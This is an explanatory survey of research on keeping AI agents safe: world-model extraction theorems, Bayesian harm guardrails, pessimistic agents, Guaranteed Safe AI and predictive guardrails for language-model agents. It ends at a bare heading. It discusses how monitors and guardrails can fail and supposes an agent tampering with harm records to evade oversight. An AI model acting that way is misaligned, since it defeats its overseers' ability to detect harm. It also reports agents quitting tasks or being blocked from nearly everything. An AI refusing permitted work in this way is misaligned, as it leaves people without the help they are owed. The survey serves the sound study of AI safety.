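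Language models can judge when to stop without an explicit measure of distance. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as granting a delivery driver access to a house. Telling the models they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

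The models responded very differently. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score more than doubled, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. Helpfulness fell only slightly, but the loss may be larger in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks in which going ahead was often a mistake. Another language model did the scoring. The method also does not limit how often an agent will fail to recognise a danger.

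### Whether the predictive model has gone or moved

On one reading, Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent does without a predictive model. It stores candidate policies, their weights and a list of past advice. It can't predict what will happen after any action, and in the first version of the problem the environment needn't have any regular dynamics to predict. The mentor doesn't need a model either. A policy can be safe because generations of people have refined it by trial and error, even if nobody who follows it can explain why it works.

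On the other reading, the mentor and the similarity measure contain the model that the agent lacks. A mentor who acts safely in a situation nobody has met before usually has some idea of what the actions will do. The similarity measure also has to reflect consequences. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly for spots over 3 mm, to use an example from Plaut and colleagues, the measure would have to treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different, and its designer would need to know that. This requirement is hard to drop. A single mistake can be fatal, so without local generalisation an agent can't avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help, even if the inputs are smooth and the mentor class has finite VC dimension.

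I think the first reading correctly describes the agent, and the second correctly describes the knowledge that makes it safe. That knowledge is still less than a full model, because many different worlds are compatible with the same mentor and the same similarity measure. The agent is safe in all of them without finding out which one it is in. The drawback is that it has no basis for judging an action the mentor would never take, even if that action is safer and more rewarding.

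## The theorem that general agents contain world models

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent only has to match its mentor, so we can't expect it to work out how to do a new task. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that can take on new tasks. They prove that an agent that reliably achieves many different multi-step goals must have learned how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. This holds even if the agent learned by a model-free method, because anyone who can query its policy can calculate those probabilities from its choices.

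The result goes against "Intelligence without representation" (1991), in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that machines can behave intelligently by reacting to what they sense without building an internal representation. The success of model-free agents on a wide range of tasks had seemed to support this view.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The simplest goal in the theorem is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives, and its depth is then that of the longest one. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair takes ten actions that must all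 succeed, the goal has a depth of 10.

The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible agent in the same environment. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth $n$, although the proof uses only a small set of those goals. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent learned or what its internal structure is.

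The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the state exactly and always makes the same choice when given the same history and goal. A world model here means an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with a limit on the error.

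### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

Suppose someone wants to know how often a robot slips when it drives forward on gravel. They offer the robot two ways to succeed:

- Press the left button, then drive onto the gravel ten times and slip **at most** $k$ times.
- Press the right button, then drive onto the gravel ten times and slip **more than** $k$ times.

The robot's first action shows which option it has chosen. If it slips 30% of the time, it has a 38% chance of slipping at most twice in ten tries and a 65% chance of slipping at most three times. A perfect agent therefore presses the right button when $k$ is 0, 1 or 2, and the left button when $k$ is 3 or more. It switches at three slips out of ten, which gives an estimate of 0.3 for the slip rate.

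An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.4, it may already press the left button at $k=2$, because its 38% chance of success is more than 60% of the best available chance, 62%. The estimate would then be 0.2.

Richens and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that raises $k$ step by step and looks for the switch. It repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state. The algorithm needs only the first action the agent would take, so the robot doesn't have to go near the gravel. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations. At 25 attempts per goal, that makes about 50,000 questions, or roughly 10,000 if the algorithm finds each switch by repeatedly halving the range.

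Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the first action adds one more, so 25 attempts correspond to a depth of 51. In terms of depth, the error is at most

$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The bound shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 451 has the same bound as one that achieves nine tenths of the best possible rate at depth 51.

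### Rare disasters

With $n=51$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error for an outcome with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.105. For a disaster with probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.0067, more than six times that probability, so the agent may treat the disaster as impossible or as more than seven times as likely as it is.

Even a perfect agent's choices on the goals in the proof might not reveal this probability. In 25 attempts, the agent has a 97.5% chance of seeing no disaster, so it always chooses the "at most $k$" option, just as it would if the disaster could never happen. It would make the same choices for any probability up to about 2.7%.

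At the same failure rate, the bound falls to 0.001 only at a depth of about 2,200, and to 0.0001 only at about 222,000. Even risks this small add up over a long run. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited depth or some failures need not learn every low-probability transition. This hardly matters for most tasks, but a safety guarantee often depends on those transitions.

### Irreversible harm and immediate outcomes

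In the proof, the agent returns to the same state for repeated attempts, so the theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other. This assumption rules out irreversible harm. If the gravel hid a pit that the robot couldn't climb out of, the theorem wouldn't apply.

Richens and colleagues suggest that simple tasks could explain how animals came to have world models. An animal that risks death may have to succeed without repeated attempts, which requires the kind of competence the theorem describes. This is plausible, but an environment where death is permanent violates the theorem's assumptions.

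The paper's other theorem concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Suppose a car must avoid a collision at the next step, and braking is safer than steering. It should brake whether the respective collision risks are 1% and 2% or 50% and 60%. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal and the probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1.

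Brooks's view therefore still stands for machines that only react to what is in front of them. They may need only a ranking of actions, but a ranking doesn't show whether the safest action is safe enough.

Richens and colleagues contrast their result with the "good regulator theorem" from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They argue that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model. But the policy could be to take the same action in every state, which requires no knowledge of what the action does.

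Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out a related problem with testing. If one answer is almost always right, an agent can score well by always giving it, without making any useful predictions. Questions about rare disasters have this problem, since an agent that always answers "no disaster" is right 99.9% of the time when the probability of a disaster is 0.001.

### The experiment with 20 states

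Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
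|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's standard and the bound guaranteed nothing. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the agents with the most training. The average error was lower for agents that could handle deeper goals, and it fell with depth at about the same rate as the theorem's bound.

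These agents were model-based. They estimated the transition probabilities from their training data and planned with the estimates. The algorithm had access only to their choices, so the experiment tests whether the algorithm can recover a model from behaviour, but not whether a model-free agent would acquire one.

Deeper questions stopped helping after a point, probably because the algorithm had already recovered nearly everything the agents had learned. An agent that takes 10,000 steps across 100 combinations of state and action tries each about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03, close to the error in the table. The recovered model therefore seems to contain the agent's own mistakes, which more questions would not remove.

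### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly between actions. The failure rate must now be below 1/2, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin between the two options and still have at least half the best possible chance of success. Its choices would then give no information.

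The error bound is also weaker. At a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, it rises from 0.105 to about 0.19 for a transition probability of 0.5. For a transition probability of 0.001, it rises to about 0.07, which is about 70 times the probability itself.

Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if all states look identical to it. This is possible because the goals in the proof refer to true states and have no time limit. After its first action, the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. It needs to know only which of the two options is more likely to succeed, and it may reach the goal without realising it. If the goals instead refer to what the agent can observe, and all states look the same, the agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the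 agent were penalised for taking too long.

Another of his theorems requires agents to be good only at very simple goals, such as a choice between slipping three times in a row and not slipping ten times in a row. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below 1/2, the error falls roughly in proportion to $\log n/n$. This theorem is more relevant to real agents because they have to be good at far fewer goals.

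### Whether real agents are competent enough

An agent that does well on most goals may fail badly on a few. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth for any imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone. Small shortfalls can add up, so an agent that is 99% as good as the best one at a sub-goal it must repeat 500 times has less than 1% of the best agent's chance of success.

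This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which applies to a fixed depth. But they point out that for any failure rate below 1, the model becomes as accurate as desired if the depth is large enough. An imperfect agent of this kind can't keep its failure rate fixed as the depth grows, so its model's accuracy may have a limit.

Nayebi requires only a low average failure rate over a chosen set of test goals, and allows the agent to choose at random, so the conclusion is also about average error. If the average error over 2,000 transitions is 0.01, up to 20 of them could be completely wrong, and these might be the dangerous ones. Nayebi also stresses that the tests determine what the agent has to know. No theorem of this type can show that an agent must make a distinction that its goals never test.

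When the agent can't see the full state, even perfect answers to simple bets may not be enough to recover the environment's probabilities. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities in which the agent should make the same yes-or-no bet on every test. A bet on whether an event will happen reveals only whether its probability is above or below one half. To recover the probability itself, the tester has to compare the event with a series of lotteries that have known odds.

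### Adapting to new environments

The theorem is about new goals in a fixed environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already proved a similar result for changes in the environment itself. They showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model, which describes what influences what as well as how often things occur together.

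Suppose a program diagnoses a disease from a blood test, and the disease and positive results usually occur together in its training data. If a faulty batch of kits gives random results, the program should ignore the test. If the disease becomes more common, positive results will too, and the test is still informative. To respond correctly to both changes, the program has to represent that the disease causes the test result, not the reverse. The frequencies in its training data generally can't determine which one causes the other.

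The theorem's shifts include every change that transforms one variable without reference to the others, and random mixtures of such changes. Anyone who knows the agent's optimal policy after each shift can reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities of everything that affects the outcome. This works for almost all decision problems the theorem covers. If the policies are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such shifts. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses this sort of model to plan in an unknown environment by tracking both the likely state and the likely shift.

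The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the outcome by changing the environment, such as diagnosis. Treatment does, so the theorem doesn't apply to the insulin policies that did worse on new patients. It excludes Markov decision processes for the same reason.

Together, the two theorems suggest that adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, one of which influences the other. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal with the transition probabilities alone, but these generally don't show which variable is the cause.

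Transition probabilities also don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion, as Nayebi proves. Suppose each of two drugs cures half of all patients. They might cure the same half or opposite halves, and the cure rates would be the same either way. This limit matters if harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

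### Whether a safety guarantee needs this model

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. The theorem supports this in the sense that, for the environments and error bounds it covers, a generally competent agent must have a model. A programmer can still use a model-free method, but if the resulting agent is good enough at enough goals, its policy will contain the environment's transition probabilities.

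Whether such an agent has a world model depends partly on the definition. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes the term as still ambiguous and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. But a policy outputs actions, and someone has to run the extraction algorithm to turn them into predictions. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the information is in the policy, and the agent may not use it to plan.

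The theorem doesn't support the separate claim that a safety guarantee requires a model. An agent can be safe without being competent at many goals. A robot that never leaves its charging station may be safe, but it fails at nearly everything. The agent with the distance check can avoid catastrophe by matching its mentor, without ever having to show that it could slip on gravel more than three times out of ten. Neither agent meets the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't imply that either contains a model.

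The theorem also describes an agent that is already competent, and it does not bound the harm the agent did while learning. For example, a robot may know how often it slips because it has slipped hundreds of times.

Having a world model does not make an agent safe either. Thompson sampling had one in the button world and still pressed the fatal button. The goals in this theorem include bringing about any outcome more than $k$ times, so the agents have to be good at causing harmful outcomes too. Whether they cause harm depends on the goals people give them.

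The theorem rules out, in the environments it covers, a highly general agent whose policy contains no information about how the world works. An agent that is both safe and able to pursue almost any long-term goal will therefore have a world model, whether or not its safety depends on one.

### Extracting the model to make an agent safer

Richens and colleagues see a use for their result in safety. Several safety proposals need an accurate predictive model of the agent's environment, for example to verify that a plan is safe before the agent carries it out. A major obstacle is that model-free agents may become capable in environments that people can't model themselves. The theorem suggests that people could instead extract a model from the agent. The extracted model should also become more accurate as the agent gets better at long-term goals, which is when some of the most serious safety problems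 arise.

The mathematics supports the first step of this argument, since the algorithm works for any agent and environment that meet the assumptions. Using the extracted model for safety is much harder, because someone first has to know that the agent's failure rate is low. Checking this means comparing the agent with the best possible one, which usually requires knowing the transition probabilities that the algorithm is supposed to reveal.

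Lu and colleagues show that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks nearly optimal. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore can't tell whether it plans badly with an accurate model or plans well with a false one.

An alternative is to check transitions one at a time. For each one, a filter uses the agent's answers to either-or questions and certifies the transition only if its true probability lies in the range those answers imply. On certified transitions, the error bound can be much tighter. In one comparison at a depth of 100, it was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the bound from Richens and colleagues.

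The researchers also tried this in a simulated maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently found a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones, it often got stuck in loops.

But the filter can't certify anything without the true transition probability or a reliable estimate of it. It can identify which parts of a known environment an agent understands, though it can't discover an unknown danger. Lu and colleagues call the result a "scoped audit" that depends on a trusted test environment, and they state that such verification methods don't apply in a fully unknown world without further assumptions.

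The algorithm can also get probabilities wrong when the agent is cautious. Suppose an agent has learned never to cause an explosion deliberately, so that when offered a choice between at most $k$ explosions and more than $k$, it always chooses the first. The algorithm would record the probability of an explosion as zero, as it would for an agent that believed explosions were impossible. The cautious agent fails the theorem's standard on goals that require explosions, so the error bound doesn't apply, but we couldn't tell that from its answers. The extracted model could therefore be least reliable about the harms the agent is best at avoiding.

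The number of questions is also a practical obstacle. A world described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, and so more than $10^{18}$ pairs of states to ask about for each action. Richens and colleagues leave it to future work to develop scalable extraction algorithms and find ways to use the results for safety.

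## Proposals to bound harm with a set of candidate world models

A safety check that uses a world model is only as reliable as the model, whether people write it themselves, learn it from data or extract it from an agent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) still argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety claims for powerful AI should rest on explicit models, because tests can't cover every situation a system will meet. Other researchers have studied how an agent can act safely when it doesn't know which of many candidate models is true.

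### Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

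Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. Suppose an AI system orders DNA from a synthesis machine. A verifier can compare each order with a list of banned sequences without predicting anything. But to verify that no order will make anyone ill, it needs a model that connects sequences with illness. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this argument to many specifications, but not all. They also list useful projects that need little modelling, such as a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials.

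The model can be inexact, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate, which means allowing for more than can really happen. For example, a pedestrian's path is hard to predict, so a self-driving car's model can allow for movement in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the car stays out of the area the pedestrian could reach in the next two seconds, which extends 6 metres in every direction, it won't hit them wherever they go. But if the pedestrian can run at 5 metres per second, they could get 10 metres away in that time. A proof that the car will avoid them would still be correct about the model, but it would no longer guarantee that the real car will.

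Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 0, the only assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design. Level 1 uses a learned black-box simulator, level 3 uses causal models that experts have fully audited, and level 4 uses a model proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5, like level 0, has no explicit world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Meeting such a specification may be feasible for a simple component such as a sensor. It can't work for an agent that must survive a choice among unlabelled actions, since every action is fatal in some possible world.

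The paper also suggests that researchers could do without a separate world model by converting a black-box policy into a readable one and proving that it is safe. This may be harder, since a policy that plays chess well is more complex than the rules of chess. By the paper's argument, a proof about outcomes would still need some assumption about what the policy's actions lead to.

### A limit on harm when the true theory is unknown

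Suppose a committee has to approve an action. One member has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows who. A majority vote could overrule that member. Following whoever predicts the most harm would be safe, but then a single member with an absurd theory could veto any action.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, weight each theory by how well it fits the evidence. Theory $i$ has a prior probability $P(i)$, a posterior probability $P(i\mid D)$ after the data $D$, and a predicted probability $h_i(a)$ that action $a$ causes harm. If $i^*$ is the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every step and for every action:

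$$h_{i^*}(a)\le\frac{\max_i\,P(i\mid D)\,h_i(a)}{\delta\,P(i^*)} .$$

The proof relies on the true theory being one of the candidates, which means its own product $P(i^*\mid D)\,h_{i^*}(a)$ can't exceed the maximum. Dividing the maximum by $P(i^*\mid D)$ would therefore bound the true harm, but that posterior is unknown. Because the true theory generated the data, the probability that its posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$, so $\delta P(i^*)$ can replace the unknown posterior.

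If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the denominator is 0.0005. With a harm limit of 1%, the guardrail accepts an action only if the maximum is at most $0.01\times0.0005=5\times10^{-6}$. A theory with a posterior of one in 100,000 can therefore block the action if it predicts harm with certainty, since the bound is then 2%.

The guardrail can also block actions when there is almost no doubt about which theory is true. Suppose the true theory's posterior is close to 1, and it correctly predicts a one-in-100,000 chance of harm. The bound is again 2%, because dividing by 0.0005 multiplies every estimate by 2,000. With enough independent data from a fixed source, the division becomes unnecessary, but the result doesn't specify how much data is enough. An agent whose choices affect what it sees doesn't get such data.

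A second bound excludes the least plausible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory always stays in this set, so the true harm is at most the highest harm predicted by any theory in the set.

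With the same numbers, $\alpha$ has to be just under 0.0005. The theory with a posterior of one in 100,000 then drops out of the set, and a well-established prediction of a one in 100,000 chance of harm counts as one in 100,000. But a theory with a posterior of 0.1% stays in the set and can still block any action by predicting that it is certain to cause harm.

Both bounds depend on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows. If the designers assume it is 0.01 and the correct figure is 0.0001, the $\alpha$ they choose is too high for the theorem to guarantee anything.

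The developers don't have to define harm, but they need data about it. As long as the recording process works, a theory about actual harm and one about recorded harm fit the data equally well. If an agent tampers with the records, the evidence then favours the theory about recorded harm, which doesn't count unrecorded harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest keeping both theories in the set. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

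### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features. A hidden subset of the features earns rewards, and each of the 1,024 possible subsets is a candidate theory. A lever's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so seeking high rewards also increases the risk of an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends without harm if the guardrail rejects every lever.

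Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail based on the second bound rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to zero, so there were few deaths and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rarely rejected an action and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the predictions of all the theories.

The theorem doesn't cover the more useful values of $\alpha$. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee above about 0.001. With large values of $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of levers with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

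Bengio and colleagues also tested a guardrail that was given the true theory. There were almost no deaths under strict limits but many when the limit was 10% per pull. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93%.

### An agent that plans for the worst plausible model

A guardrail vets actions that an agent has already proposed. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build the caution into the agent's planning:

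1. The agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and takes the most probable ones until together they exceed a share $\beta$ of the total.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. It prefers the policy for which this worst case is best.
3. It then draws one world model and one model of its mentor at random, according to their probabilities. If the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's worst case, by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over if every policy has a worst case of zero.

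Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 in every model. A new action gives 0.9 in two models, which have probabilities of 60% and 34%, and 0 in a third, which has a probability of 6%. An ordinary reward maximiser picks the new action because its expected reward is about 0.85. With $\beta=0.95$, the first two models' combined probability of 94% is too low, so the agent includes the third model and prefers the familiar action. With $\beta=0.9$, the agent leaves out the third model and tries the new action.

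If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to define "bad" or even think of the event. For any such event, for example a reactor meltdown, the proof constructs a copy of the true world in which reward is zero for ever once the event has happened. Until then, the two worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the copy among its plausible models. The worst case for causing a meltdown is then zero reward, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

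The agent avoids anything unprecedented here because the copy turns into hell. The theorem about curious agents uses a similar copy that turns into heaven, which forces those agents to try everything.

The probability that this protection fails is at most $(1-\beta)/w_E$, where $w_E$ is the prior probability of the copy. If that prior is one in a million, 99% confidence requires $1-\beta$ to be at most $10^{-8}$. The agent must then plan for the worst case among models that together hold all but one hundred-millionth of its probability. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the data raise the true model's probability. The same data also raise the copy's probability.

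The proof applies to good events too. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first meltdown may also avoid producing the first cure for a disease, because both are unprecedented. The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar situations. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

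In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never has to ask. The theorem doesn't cover catastrophes that the mentor causes, and there is no practical algorithm except for very simple sets of models.

### When no candidate is true

The bounds and the pessimistic agent depend on the true theory being among the candidates, which is uncertain in a new environment. If the true theory is missing, its prior is zero and the formula divides by zero.

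Suppose an agent controls a water main and has only seen mild weather. Its theories differ on how fast pressure builds up, but none of them includes frost. On the first freezing night, every theory, even the most pessimistic, predicts that stopping the flow is harmless. The agent stops the flow, the water freezes and the pipe bursts. More data from mild weather would only have made the agent more confident.

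One remedy is to include far more theories. Cohen and Hutter point out that including all the computable ones would make their assumption innocuous, but computing with so many is intractable. A larger set also weakens Bengio and colleagues' first bound, because the same total prior has to cover more theories. If a million theories share the prior equally and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound multiplies every estimate by 20 million. Adding theories to avoid leaving out the true one therefore makes the guardrail more likely to block everything.

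When the true theory is not among the candidates and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest overall to those of the true theory. Such a theory can still be wrong about harm. If frost occurs on one day in 1,000, a theory that ignores frost may fit the other 999 days perfectly.

Overapproximation and the robot models' error bars both avoid the need for one exactly correct theory, but reality must still lie within the range they allow. The open problems that Bengio and colleagues list include finding bounds that need only partial theories. People can describe what could go wrong without first explaining the whole world, and an agent might be able to do something similar.

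Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a trusted backup if observations don't match the model. A backup is needed because some systems, such as a self-driving car in traffic, can't simply be switched off. This approach works only if the mismatch shows up before the damage and the backup is safe in conditions the model left out, so safety again depends on a fallback policy.

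### Criticism of Guaranteed Safe AI

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself or the possibility of a short circuit in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

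Dickson adds that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, responds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She proposes checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. If none can, the virus can't infect people. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but a model can overestimate danger and still be sound.

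This is a much smaller problem than simulating a body, though a guarantee would still need a reliable model of how proteins interact. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a sequence directly into human DNA with a gene-editing tool.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gives a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. He describes an earlier proposal with Max Tegmark in which the synthesis machine would accept only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board could draw up. The machine would then need no model of the body, because the list, like a rover's known safe set, contains the knowledge that keeps people safe. The machine would also reject any useful sequence that nobody has approved.

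Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who proves a system safe in a model must still show that the model matches reality, so in his view the method only replaces one problem with another. Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This helps people find mistaken assumptions, but it doesn't make the assumptions true.

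They also argue that the guarantee can account for model errors. If the model has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe under the model will stay safe for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least about 90%. For 10,000 steps, that bound falls to about 37%. Someone still has to justify the 0.01%, which is hard in an environment that nobody has observed.

Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods at best. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough if a backup controller is available. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still recover control after the next step or two. SOOPER's switching rule for the race car uses a similar idea, and it too relies on a safe backup.

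Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware". He complained that its advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that it is feasible, but cite a need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. Ammann accepts that it is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but considers it a good fit for electrical grids and supply chains. Those uses could be valuable, but they leave out much of what people want general AI to do.

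### Verification tools and models that track their own errors

The main test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple led at first. It aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. In late 2025, ARIA dropped the part that would have developed specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway.

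In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and verification. She also thinks a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Software suits the method because its rules are already formal. The revised plan still includes physical systems such as power grids, where someone has to supply a model of the surroundings.

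Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proof search, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit. Better provers don't help with a hazard that is missing from the model.

An agent might at least be able to tell where its learned model is unreliable. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) outlines a research agenda, without experiments, for models that an agent reuses across many tasks. While the agent learns, a verifier would check its policy against the model, and the agent would estimate how far the model may differ from the real environment. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier could reject a policy change or trigger more data collection.

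Delgrange's example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. It has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because there is too little data about it, and it can do this without knowing about the forklifts.

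If something blocks the corridor, a language model would write a new model of the warehouse as a short program and revise the task to match. A verifier would look for contradictions and counterexamples, and the language model would correct the program. The robot would then act on the corrected program and collect more data. Delgrange warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent and that errors can build up over repeated revisions.

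Existing estimates of model error often assume a fixed source of data or a fully explored environment, so the plan depends on methods that can update the estimates as the robot learns. Even these methods would have trouble when a familiar place changes. If forklifts start using the main corridor one morning, data from thousands of earlier trips still support the old model. The robot can detect the error only when it observes something the model didn't predict, and by then a forklift may be too close to avoid.

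## Language-model agents that predict the consequences of their actions

Delgrange's warehouse robot would use a language model to write a new world model when the old one fails. An agent that works on a computer can use the language model as the world model. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, including software manuals and accounts of things going wrong, so these models can often describe what will happen if someone deletes a folder or changes a setting.

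The agent is usually a language model that reads a description of the screen, proposes an action such as a click or a command, and then reads the result. A predictive guardrail checks each action before it takes effect. A language model describes what the action would do and rates the risk, and the guardrail either allows the action or sends it back for revision. The insulin shield worked in much the same way, but it used glucose forecasts instead of written descriptions.

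*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three language models could make such predictions. Given a screen and an action, the models had to pick the true next screen from two candidates. They were right 77% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did worse at planning a whole task, and a language-model judge found that only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the software's real procedure. When the researchers supplied passages from tutorials, this rose to between 85% and 95%. Newer models have long overtaken the best of the three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the exact figures are out of date. But the tutorials are prior knowledge, and an agent won't have any tutorials for undocumented software.

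### SafePred

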